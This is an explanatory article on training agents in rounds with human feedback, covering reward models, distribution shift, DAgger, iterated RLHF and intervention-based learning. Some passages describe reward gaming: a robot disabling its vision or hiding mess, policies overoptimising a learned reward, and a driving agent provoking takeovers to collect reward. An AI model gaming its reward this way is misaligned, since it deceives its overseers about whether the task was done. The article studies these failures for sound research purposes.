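# Guiding an agent with periodic human feedback during training

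## What periodic guidance is and why one round is not enough

Periodic human guidance is a way of training an artificial agent in stages. The agent acts for a while and records what happened. Training then pauses while people judge or correct part of that record, and the agent learns from their feedback before it acts again. Researchers have used the method to train video-game agents, robots and language models, mostly for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down in advance what makes it good.

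Suppose a household robot has to learn such a task, tidying a living room the way its owner would like. The robot is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and sees the result. Its observations include camera images, and its actions include closing a gripper around a cup. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each observation. Its experience is the record of its observations and actions, whether or not a person has judged them. A reward is a number that rates what the robot did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In imitation learning, there is no reward, and the policy learns to copy someone demonstrating the task.

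In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) reserve the term "human guidance" for input looser than a fixed reward or a step-by-step demonstration. For training in stages, it is more useful to define guidance as anything a person supplies to steer the training. This includes demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, comments and interventions, in which a person takes control from the robot or blocks its action while it is running.

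Household robots are still bad at tidying. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of systems in simulated homes, and the best score in its tidying scenario was 20.7 out of 100. The system with that score was a coding agent that wrote the robot's control programs and refined them over ten iterations. Two learned policies running without such an agent scored 0.7 and 1.6.

### Why nobody can simply write the reward down

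A hand-written reward, such as one point for every object off the floor, is the obvious way to train an agent, but it could fail in several ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the reward covers only the job, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, since the vase doesn't affect the reward. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but electrical sockets and walls need penalties too, and listing everything may not be feasible. A reward for seeing no mess is worse, because the robot could earn it by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something opaque. These are thought experiments, but it is hard to see which hand-written rule would avoid all of these problems.

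Even a rule without loopholes would lack facts that only the owner knows. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a robot to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one belongs to the speaker or where it goes. General knowledge about homes does not supply these facts, because people differ too much. For this reason, *TidyBot* (2023) rejects a single tidying plan for all users.

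So the owner has to be involved, but can't score every action. A robot that takes five actions a second makes 18,000 choices an hour, and most of them, such as turning a wrist two degrees, are impossible to judge in isolation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that people find it easier to compare whole stretches of behaviour, and that human feedback on as little as 1% of an agent's actions has been enough in some experiments. Some checks are too disruptive to repeat often, even when the question is simple. Amodei and colleagues want their robot to throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones. Asking everyone in the building whether they have lost anything would help, but nobody would put up with it every few minutes. People therefore judge a sample of the robot's behaviour, and training has to generalise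 from those judgements to the rest.

### Skill and values

Guidance can teach a skill, as when the owner takes the robot's arm and shows it how to lift a wine glass without breaking the stem. It can also convey values. The robot is able to put the half-read newspaper in the recycling, but the owner wants it left on the sofa. Value alignment is the degree to which an agent's behaviour serves what the people guiding it care about, as distinct from how skilled it is. Many researchers also use the term for the work of achieving this. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper in human-computer interaction, likewise treats alignment as something that people and agents develop, maintain and repair over time.

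One agent can be more skilled than another but worse at grasping what the user wants, as Mao and colleagues' results suggest. They scored physical manipulation separately from "context reasoning", where the robot has to pick the right drink or piece of waste using information such as the user's preferences. The robot only had to touch the right object, so poor manipulation had little effect on the context reasoning score. Of two coding agents that controlled the robot in the same way, Codex scored 32.4 on manipulation and 38.3 on context reasoning, while Claude Code scored 20.6 and 60.0. Context reasoning is only a rough proxy for values, though, because the test gave the robot the relevant preferences, and applying a stated preference is itself a kind of skill.

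A label is one recorded human judgement about one piece of experience, and it often carries both sorts of information. Suppose the owner prefers clip A, in which the robot sets a mug gently on the shelf, to clip B, in which it drops the mug into the dishwasher with a bang. The owner may want mugs on the shelf or may only have minded the bang, and the label is the same either way. While the robot is still clumsy, most labels will probably favour whichever attempt went less badly. Labels can reveal a preference between two competent ways of tidying only after the robot can do both, which is itself a reason to ask again later.

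### From comparisons to a reward

Trainers commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two clips, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, so the owner should pick A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same answer because only the difference matters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A wider gap makes the preference more reliable. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to short clips of agents' behaviour, adding up the reward over each clip, and compared it to Elo ratings in chess, which work on the same principle.

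In training, the calculation runs backwards, because the trainers have the choices and lack the rewards. They fit a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how a person would score behaviour nobody has judged. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Where the model put 73% on A and the owner did pick A, the loss is about 0.31. Had the owner picked B, it would be 1.31, and the correction would be correspondingly larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the policy to score well on this reward model. (Carried too far, this leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true human approval falls.)

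The formula simplifies how real owners give feedback, since they are sometimes tired or inconsistent. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a local approximation to a complex feedback process. But it may not need to be exact. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank behaviours correctly. The harder problem for a learning robot is that the labels cover only the clips people saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate everywhere else.

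### The robot learns, and the old judgements stop fitting

At first the robot can do little more than push things around the floor. The owner compares clips of pushing, and the reward model learns that toys near the basket are better than toys under the sofa. Training against that model works, and the robot begins to pick things up. Soon it reaches the coffee table, where it finds letters, a phone charger and a box of pills. No clip contained a box of pills, but the reward model still assigns a reward to dropping the pills into the toy basket. If that reward happens to be high, training will push the policy towards doing it.

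This is called distribution shift. When an agent's policy changes, it meets different situations, and earlier guidance becomes less relevant. The term can also cover changes from outside. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to clean in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor. In the living room, only the robot changed. Its progress made the labels out of date, and more labels on the old clips of pushing would not have helped with the pills.

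### How small errors grow, and what asking again buys

The clearest mathematics on this problem comes from imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to err, and a single error can lead it into situations the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing and may err at every remaining step. If ε is 0.001, the bound on the extra penalty is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200 steps.

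The algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses this problem. The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert records the right action for each situation the policy reaches. A new policy learns from these answers and all the earlier data, and the procedure repeats. The bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most extra cost a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 5 and ε is again 0.001, the bound is 0.5 for the 100-step task and 1 for the 200-step task.

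That result depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, so that u stays small. If a mistake can't be undone, such as smashing a vase, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Some available policy must also fit the combined data well. Finally, the proof requires a number of rounds that grows with uT and a training loss with mathematically convenient properties that neural networks generally lack.

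The experimental results were better than the theory suggested. In a kart-racing game, a human expert supplied the steering for about 1,000 game images per round. A policy trained only on the expert's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and it never did after fifteen. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained only on the program's play regularly got Mario stuck against obstacles, a position the program would never have been in.

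Later work has narrowed the case for asking again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of pure imitation can also grow only linearly with task length. This requires a logarithmic loss, like the one described for reward models, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and whose policy the learner can represent. Under those conditions, interactive questioning does not generally reduce the number of whole runs the expert has to annotate. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single labelled situations instead of whole runs. They proved that asking about the learner's own situations then does better than pure imitation, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss and that an interactive answer does not take too much more effort than an ordinary demonstrated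 step. On several simulated movement tasks, their method matched or beat pure imitation with half as many labels, though pretrained networks stood in for the human expert.

Robots may be the harder case because their actions are continuous, like the angle of a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which imitation error grows exponentially with task length, even when the physical system is stable and the expert's behaviour is simple. The result holds for smooth, simple policies that learn from expert data alone. Committing to several actions at a time or learning from sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid this growth. The result also describes a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length on a simulated walker with continuous actions. The benefit of repeated questioning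 therefore has to be measured for each robot.

These theorems assume an expert who knows the right action. They don't cover comparisons, or an owner whose wishes the agent has to learn. The reason for going back to people still applies, because the owner can't judge what the agent does about the pills until it has got as far as the coffee table.

### The loop

Training therefore runs in rounds. The robot collects experience with its current policy, people answer questions about part of it, and an update fits the reward model or the policy to the new and old labels. A test in rooms not used for training then checks whether the robot has become more capable and, separately, whether the owner likes what it does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual version for feedback given as comparisons, which starts with a policy that acts at random and repeatedly collects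 experience, asks for comparisons, fits the reward model and trains the policy, with no separate test. The interval is the amount of training or experience between requests for guidance. The gate is the rule or person that decides when a question or control passes to the human. At some point the robot may enter the self-improvement stage, in which it goes on learning from its own experience with little or no new guidance.

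## Organising the cycle from first agent to self-improvement

A full training run needs a first agent before the loop can begin, and a decision about people's role at the end of each round. For the tidying robot, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Obtain a first agent. A policy learns to copy the owner's demonstrations, or the trainers start from a network already trained on other data.
2. Run the agent and record its experience.
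3. Collect guidance on part of that experience.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
5. Retrain the policy against the new reward model.
6. Test the policy in unfamiliar rooms, with people judging the results.
7. Go back to step 2, or reduce the human's part.

Demonstrations and interventions can train the policy directly, so trainers who use them may not need a reward model and can then skip step 4. People have to judge the test in step 6 because the policy has just been trained to score well on the reward model, which makes a high score from that model weak evidence that the policy performs well.

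A first agent that acts at random may be enough in a simple game, but not when people have to talk to the agent or set it tasks. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that agents that had not first learned to imitate people moved at random and spoke nonsense, so people could hardly interact with them, and giving them feedback was harder still. If a robot only twitches in a corner, its owner has no useful preference between two clips of it.

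### An early scheme for the whole sequence

Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) proposed an early explicit version of the sequence in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*. They modelled it on how people teach one another. A swimming teacher, for instance, shows the stroke, steps in while the pupil tries it, and later only comments from the poolside.

The scheme has four stages, and the person gives up some control at each one. In the demonstration stage, the person does the task and the policy learns to copy it, while a second algorithm infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. In the intervention stage, the agent does the task while the person watches, takes over when it is about to fail, and then hands control back. The trainers add these corrections to the demonstrations and use the combined dataset to update both the policy and the reward. In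 the evaluation stage, the person only scores what the agent does. In the fourth stage, the agent practises by reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of the person. For a new task, the sequence starts again from demonstrations.

Waytowich and colleagues ran no experiments, but *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages on a simulated drone that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a small platform. Four people flew it with a game controller under three conditions. In one, they only gave demonstrations. In another, an untrained policy flew from the start and they only intervened. In the combined condition, they demonstrated for the first half of the episodes and intervened during the second half. The policy kept updating in the background,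 so corrections took effect during the session.

After 20 episodes, the combined method landed the drone in 90.25% of test runs, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the figures were 74.75% and 54%. Interventions alone did worst, probably because people had to keep correcting a policy that had learned nothing yet. Over 20 episodes, the combined method used about 1,575 recorded human actions, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone. At 10.5 actions a second, that is about two and a half minutes of human control instead of four.

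As in the kart-racing experiment, the likely explanation is that good demonstrations rarely show a recovery, while interventions do. Unlike the expert in DAgger, the person could also take control to prevent a crash.

The count of recorded actions understates the human effort, because the person had to watch the drone the whole time. With only four participants, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The switch from demonstrations to interventions always came at the halfway point. Goecks and colleagues suspected that there is a best time to switch, which may differ between operators, but they did not look for it.

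They also tried reinforcement learning without any human data, rewarding the drone only when it landed successfully. When the drone descended automatically and the policy controlled only two of the four commands, the policy reached a 100% success rate after about 500 episodes. With all four commands, it could not land after 1,000 episodes. A policy that never lands by chance gets no reward to learn from, which is another reason to begin with demonstrations.

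Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, later connected the early stages of the cycle to the last by using reinforcement learning to further train policies that had first learned from human demonstrations and interventions. These policies learned faster and with fewer interactions than the leading algorithms of the time.

### Two rounds in a simulated playhouse

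The drone experiment used short sessions with one person at a time. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) ran the full cycle on a far larger scale at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their agents followed instructions and answered questions in a simulated 3D house full of toys and furniture.

The first agent learned by imitating people. Pairs of people played together in the house, where one made up tasks and questions for the other to carry out or answer, and a policy learned to copy the second player. People then gave this agent instructions in five-minute episodes. In some episodes, a second person watched, took over when the agent was failing, and handed control back after completing the task.

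Annotators watched recordings from the agent's point of view and marked the moments when it made progress towards the goal or moved away from it. In one episode, a player asked the agent to take a tissue roll to the bathtub. The agent received positive marks for picking up the roll and putting it in the right place, and a negative mark for dropping it on the floor. The annotators made about 14 marks per episode, and 5.1 million across 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had a single annotator. The researchers asked annotators to mark moments rather than compare episodes because open-ended episodes, with different rooms and tasks, are too dissimilar to compare.

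The Bradley-Terry formula still turns the marks into a reward, but it now compares two moments of one episode instead of two clips. The reward model assigns a utility U to everything that has happened in the episode so far. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. If there is no mark between two moments, training pulls their utilities together. The agent's reward at step t is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t). Suppose U rises from 1 to 3 when the agent picks up the tissue roll and falls back to 1 when it drops it. The agent receives +2 and then −2, so it gains almost nothing by picking things up and dropping them again.

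For reinforcement learning, the simulator recreated the original room and replayed the person's recorded instructions while the agent acted freely, so people did not have to play live with the agent during training. However, the agent could not practise real back-and-forth conversation, because it would get no answer if it asked a clarifying question. Throughout this phase, the agent also kept learning by imitating human play.

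In live tests after this training, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, 93% of the human players' rate. Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. That agent did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests that people made up, which supports the case for using human feedback rather than hand-written rewards.

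All of this amounts to one round of reward learning. To see whether another round would help, the researchers picked a single task, building a tower. They prompted people to ask the imitation agent for towers, and people came up with their own variations, such as towers made of particular objects or in particular places. The researchers collected 55,000 of these episodes, had them annotated with the same kinds of marks, and trained a reward model and a new agent. Then they put the new agent in front of people, collected and annotated another 66,000 episodes, added these to the first set, and trained again. In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the weights of the imitation agent. DeepMind published the success rates:

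| Builder | Tower-building episodes used for the reward model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | None | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 55,000 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 121,000 | 72% |
| Human players | – | 61% |

The first round added 29 percentage points and the second added 15, enough to overtake the human players. It is less clear how much of the second gain came from collecting feedback on the new agent. The second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, and it was not compared with a model trained on 121,000 episodes of the old agent. The new episodes probably mattered, though, because the old agent failed at 72% of towers, so its episodes rarely included the final stages of a successful tower.

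The experiment covered only one task and two rounds. At five minutes an episode, those rounds took about 10,000 hours of play, not counting annotation. The marks may also make the agent short-sighted. If annotators usually mark taking a block off the tower as a step backwards, the agent may be less likely to dismantle a crooked tower, even when it can't finish the task otherwise.

### What to carry over from one round to the next

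In the playhouse, the second round kept the old labels, used only the newest reward model and reset the policy to its starting point. These decisions were reasonable, but the researchers did not test alternatives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested alternatives over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a language model that follows written instructions.

Their policy was a small network with 410 million parameters, first trained on examples of good answers. In each round, it wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for a human judge and picked the better answer in each pair. A second reward model was trained on these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Because the judge was a model, the researchers could measure "true" approval at any point in training,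 which would be very expensive with people, and see when overoptimisation set in.

They plotted the reward model's scores and the judge's against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π, it is

KL = average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where the average runs over answers written by the new policy. A KL of 0 means that nothing has changed. When KL is 50, the new policy's answers are typically about e⁵⁰ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. That sounds extreme, but an answer consists of many words, and small changes in the probability of each one multiply. After a single round, policies that moved past a KL of about 200 did so badly that their true score fell below zero. After four rounds, every way of combining the data that the researchers tried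 avoided this collapse.

The reward model can train on the latest round's labels, on a sample from all rounds that is no larger than one round, or on all the labels collected so far. Using all the labels clearly worked best. The sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the full set held 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. However, keeping every label makes training the reward model take longer each round.

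**Which reward models to use.** A policy can train against the newest reward model or a combination of all the models so far. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their weights into a single network, and taking the lowest score any of them gave. Taking the lowest score is meant to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistake, since it has to score well on the others too. With reward models of 70 million parameters, combining them brought little improvement over using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling all the labels. Pooling is still simpler, because the policy needs only one reward model during training.

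**Where to restart the policy.** Discarding the trained policy and restarting each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round inherited its mistakes, and some had already overoptimised in ways that a better reward model could not fix. On average, the true scores of continued policies never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their answers had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose from. A compromise was to restart partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. This improved steadily over the rounds, but it could not repair the worst runs and did not catch up with a full restart. With a full restart, however, each round must relearn whatever was good about the last policy and has only limited training in which to improve on it.

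The safest approach was therefore to keep all the labels and train a fresh policy each round, as the playhouse researchers did. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that such a loop will converge. Ideally, training would reach a stable reward model, one that would not change if the trainers optimised a policy against it, collected new labels and refitted it. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards that point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the resulting behaviour. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in reward can make a very different policy optimal.

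Their results may not carry over to robots, because the models were small and the policy wrote single answers rather than acting over many steps. For value alignment, the simulated judge is an even more important limitation. Its preferences never changed, so a label from the first round was still correct in the fourth. Real owners change their minds. If the owner of the tidying robot gets a cat and no longer wants anything left on low shelves, the old labels will keep teaching the robot to put things there. Pooling all the labels is a sensible default, but trainers should probably remove or recheck those that people may no longer agree with.

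### Restarting at a larger scale

Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues (2026) also preferred fresh starts when training an agent that acts over many steps. In *Qwen-CUA*, they trained the agent to operate a computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. The agent has 397 billion parameters, almost a thousand times as many as Wolf's policy.

Each iteration begins with updated "teacher" policies producing new demonstrations of the tasks the current agent still fails. People contribute recordings of themselves working through long tasks, some in specialist software for design and 3D graphics. The developers collect extra examples where the agent is weak, filter everything for quality, and train a new agent on the resulting mixture. Every new agent starts from the same saved network instead of from the previous agent. Improvements therefore pass from one iteration to the next through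 the data, and the side effects of earlier training do not build up in the weights.

The developers then train the new agent with reinforcement learning. To choose suitable tasks, they have the agent attempt each candidate task eight times and keep only those where between one and seven attempts succeed. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so a success is 0.75 above average and a failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

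The final iteration also shows why testing has to continue during training. On tasks held back from training, the agent scored 0.734 before reinforcement learning and 0.770 after 800 updates. Its score then fell to 0.762 by the planned end of training at 1,000 updates, and the developers used the version from update 800. That version scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, against 73.3 for the Qwen3.7 model.

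Bai and colleagues caution that their results across iterations are not a controlled comparison, because they changed the teachers, the data and the tasks each time. Their work is evidence that restarting is practical for a very large agent, but not that it worked better than the alternatives.

People also had a different role here than in the playhouse. They supplied demonstrations, while programs set the rewards by checking the state of the computer at the end. Such a program can confirm that the agent saved a file in the right folder, but it can't detect whether the agent read private documents against the user's wishes unless somebody wrote a check for that. The method therefore suits skills that a program can verify, and it covers values only as far as the demonstrations and checks reflect them.

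### When people can step back

At some point, the trainers have to decide whether the agent can go on with less human help. Waytowich and colleagues suggested three possible triggers for moving from one stage to the next. The trainers could switch when the agent reaches a set level of performance, or when a person sees that it has stopped improving. They could switch when they run out of one kind of guidance. Or they could compare the agent's actions with the person's, using a quantity called the advantage:

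A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected total reward from that situation in general. The person would step back once the agent's actions have a higher advantage than the person's.

Running out of guidance is unrelated to whether the agent is ready. The advantage has a more serious problem, because its rewards come from the learned reward model. Suppose the model mistakenly gives 5 for dropping the box of pills into the toy basket and 2 for leaving it on the coffee table. The owner leaves the pills on the table, and the robot puts them in the basket. The robot has the higher advantage because of the model's mistake, and the rule would remove the only person who could have noticed it. A performance threshold avoids this problem if people do the scoring.

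None of these studies tested a complete rule for stepping back, but together they suggest several conditions that trainers should check.

People's ratings of the agent on new cases should be high enough for the job and should have levelled off. Running a fixed number of rounds is a poor substitute for checking these ratings. In Wolf's experiment, the gains shrank after about three rounds. In the playhouse, the second round still added 15 percentage points, and without it the agent would have stayed below the human players.

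Whatever takes over from people, such as a reward model, a program that checks results, or another AI system acting as judge, should also agree with them about the agent's current behaviour. Agreement on old experience is not enough, since Wolf's first-round reward models failed once the policy had moved far from the answers they had trained on. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, likewise warns that unreliable feedback, or criteria that differ from the real objective, can send improvement in the wrong direction. For the tidying robot, a camera could reliably check whether the floor is clear, so people could stop judging that fairly early while the owner went on judging where things should go.

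Wolf's overoptimised policies were very hard to repair, so trainers also need to keep the last version that people approved, in case they have to return to it, and continue to test its successors. They should be ready to bring people back when conditions change. Goecks and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves from a simulator to the real world, where it meets gusts of wind it has never encountered. A person can then resume supervising and correct the drone until it can handle them.

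Finally, the agent has to be able to learn from its own experience, which it can't do automatically. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, tested this with Trainee-Bench, a simulated workplace in which a language-model agent plays an intern. Its tasks include auditing transactions, attending meetings and planning advertising campaigns. The agent often has to find a manual or ask a colleague to finish a task. Its score is the share of checkpoints it passes in each task, averaged over the tasks.

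In one experiment, an agent worked through a set of tasks, received automatic feedback on the checkpoints it had missed, and wrote lessons from that feedback. On a second day, it attempted similar tasks with different details. The lessons made it worse overall. The score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for an agent based on GPT-4o (2024) and from 0.36 to 0.33 for one based on DeepSeek-R1. On hard tasks, their scores rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24 and from 0.21 to 0.24. Fu and colleagues found that lessons about one missed checkpoint often did not apply on the second day, when the agent failed at a different one. On easy tasks, the agent had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons it wrote may have misled it.

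They then compared self-improvement with human help, using GPT-4o on a subset of the hard tasks. People wrote hints by hand and gave the agent progressively more of them. The average score rose from 0.24 without hints to 0.83 with them. Repeated rounds of self-improvement added only 0.04.

This difference is striking, but the comparison is not a fair test of two ways of training, because the people writing the hints knew what the agent was missing and told it while it worked. The experiment did not test whether the agent could do better later without the hints. GPT-4o is also an old model. It completed 13% of tasks in the benchmark's main test, compared with 45% for GLM-5, a 2026 model, so newer agents may need less help or learn better by themselves.

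The results on two tasks are more informative than the average. In the advertising task, the agent had to read a map of potential customers and choose the best channels within a budget. It scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 with the correct customer figures, 0.85 with only a hint about which optimisation method to use, and a perfect 1.00 with both.

The other task was to plan a team outing. The agent scored 0.17 by itself, mainly because it chose a date when people were not available. Once it had the valid dates and the necessary files, it reached 0.72. Hints about which data to use, and then a complete strategy, made no further difference because the agent still got its calculations wrong. It needed practice at the calculations or a tool to do them, and more advice of that kind would have wasted people's time.

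## Choosing what people are asked to give

On the team-outing task, people kept giving the intern agent hints when it needed practice at calculation. Trainers of any agent can likewise choose the wrong form of guidance, and the form limits what the agent can learn from it. The owner of the tidying robot could show it where the mugs go (a demonstration), take over when it reaches for the newspaper (an intervention), rate its work, choose between two clips (a comparison), or explain what they want (a remark).

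### Demonstrations and comparisons

To give a demonstration, the owner steers the robot through the job, and the trainers store each observation with the action the owner chose. A policy can then learn to copy those actions. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several forms of feedback, also describes giving demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward when fitting a reward model. Demonstrating takes skill and full attention throughout, and for some tasks nobody can do it. For example, people can recognise when a six-legged robot is walking well, but they can't set the torque of every joint by hand.

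A demonstration can convey habits that the owner would never think to mention, such as turning the mug handles to the right. But it doesn't distinguish the habits the owner cares about from things they happened to do that time. It also doesn't show the owner's second choices, such as where the mugs should go when the shelf is full.

Comparisons can fill that gap. The owner picks one of two clips, the trainers store both clips and the choice, and the reward model learns from it through the Bradley-Terry formula. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can pin down a reward more tightly than demonstrations or corrections. The proof assumes that the reward for an attempt ξ is w · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists features of the attempt, such as mugs shelved and mugs broken, and w holds the weight the owner gives to each. If ξ* is a perfect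 demonstration, then

w · Φ(ξ*) ≥ w · Φ(ξ′)

for every other attempt ξ′ from the same starting point. So shelving a mug must be at least as good as leaving it on the floor, and at least as good as smashing it, but the demonstration leaves open which of those two is worse. A comparison can rank any two attempts, including two bad ones.

This result concerns what a full set of error-free comparisons could establish. A single comparison provides at most one bit of information. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that earlier researchers needed over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward. Their interface sorts similar clips into groups and lets people compare one group with another. In an expert evaluation, this produced 86.7% more recorded preferences than comparing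 pairs. Comparisons need little skill, but they leave out the reason for a choice, and answers become close to random when two clips are about equally good.

### Interventions and Proxy Value Propagation

When a person intervenes, the trainers can store both the action the agent was about to take and the one the person took instead. Copying the person's action makes use of only the second. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) used both actions to train driving agents without any reward.

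Their algorithm learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and the policy picks the action with the highest number. Q normally estimates future reward. Here it is only a stand-in for what the person wants, hence "proxy value". Training works as follows:

1. While the agent drives, the software stores each situation, the agent's action and the next situation in a "novice buffer".
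2. When the person holds down a button and drives, the software stores both the human action a_h and the agent's rejected action a_n in a "human buffer".
3. For steps in the human buffer, training pushes the value of the human action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. The loss is (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².
4. For steps in both buffers, training pulls Q(s, a) towards γ × max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This spreads the values to experience that nobody judged.
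5. The policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values, and the person goes on supervising.

Suppose the car accelerates towards a parked truck and the person takes over and brakes. Braking at that point gets a value near +1, and accelerating gets one near −1. If γ is 0.99, the target for the action one step earlier is 0.99, and ten steps earlier it is about 0.90. The targets are high because step 4 assumes that the best known action, here braking, comes next. As a side effect, the driving that led the car towards the truck also gets a high value.

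A simpler method, giving a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for rejected ones, taught the agent nothing useful in preliminary tests. Reinforcement learning requires data on what happened after an action, and nobody knows what would have happened if the car had kept accelerating. The −1 therefore can't be used, and the agent can collect the +1 by driving badly so that the person takes over.

Peng and colleagues tested the full algorithm in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. They compared it with HG-DAgger, which copies demonstrations and corrections but discards the agent's own driving, and with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), another method that imitates corrections. The reinforcement learning baseline used the simulator's hand-written reward.

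| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total training steps | Crashes in training | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 5% |
| Copying demonstrations only | 30,000 | – | – | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |

Human supervision prevented many crashes and eliminated almost all of the practice the agent would otherwise have needed. In another simulator, CARLA, agents learned to drive within 30 minutes and completed 73% of test routes. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, training took 16 minutes, and a person drove for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps.

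Spreading the values (step 4) was essential, and success in MetaDrive fell to 22% without it. Drawing half of every training batch from the human buffer also helped, because interventions become rare as the agent improves and data from its own driving would otherwise far outnumber them. In CARLA, success dropped from 73% to 33% without this balance.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Peng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each agent, and they ran fewer repeats of the rival human-guided methods than of the others. The supervisors also knew how the tests would measure success, so the results mostly concern skill.

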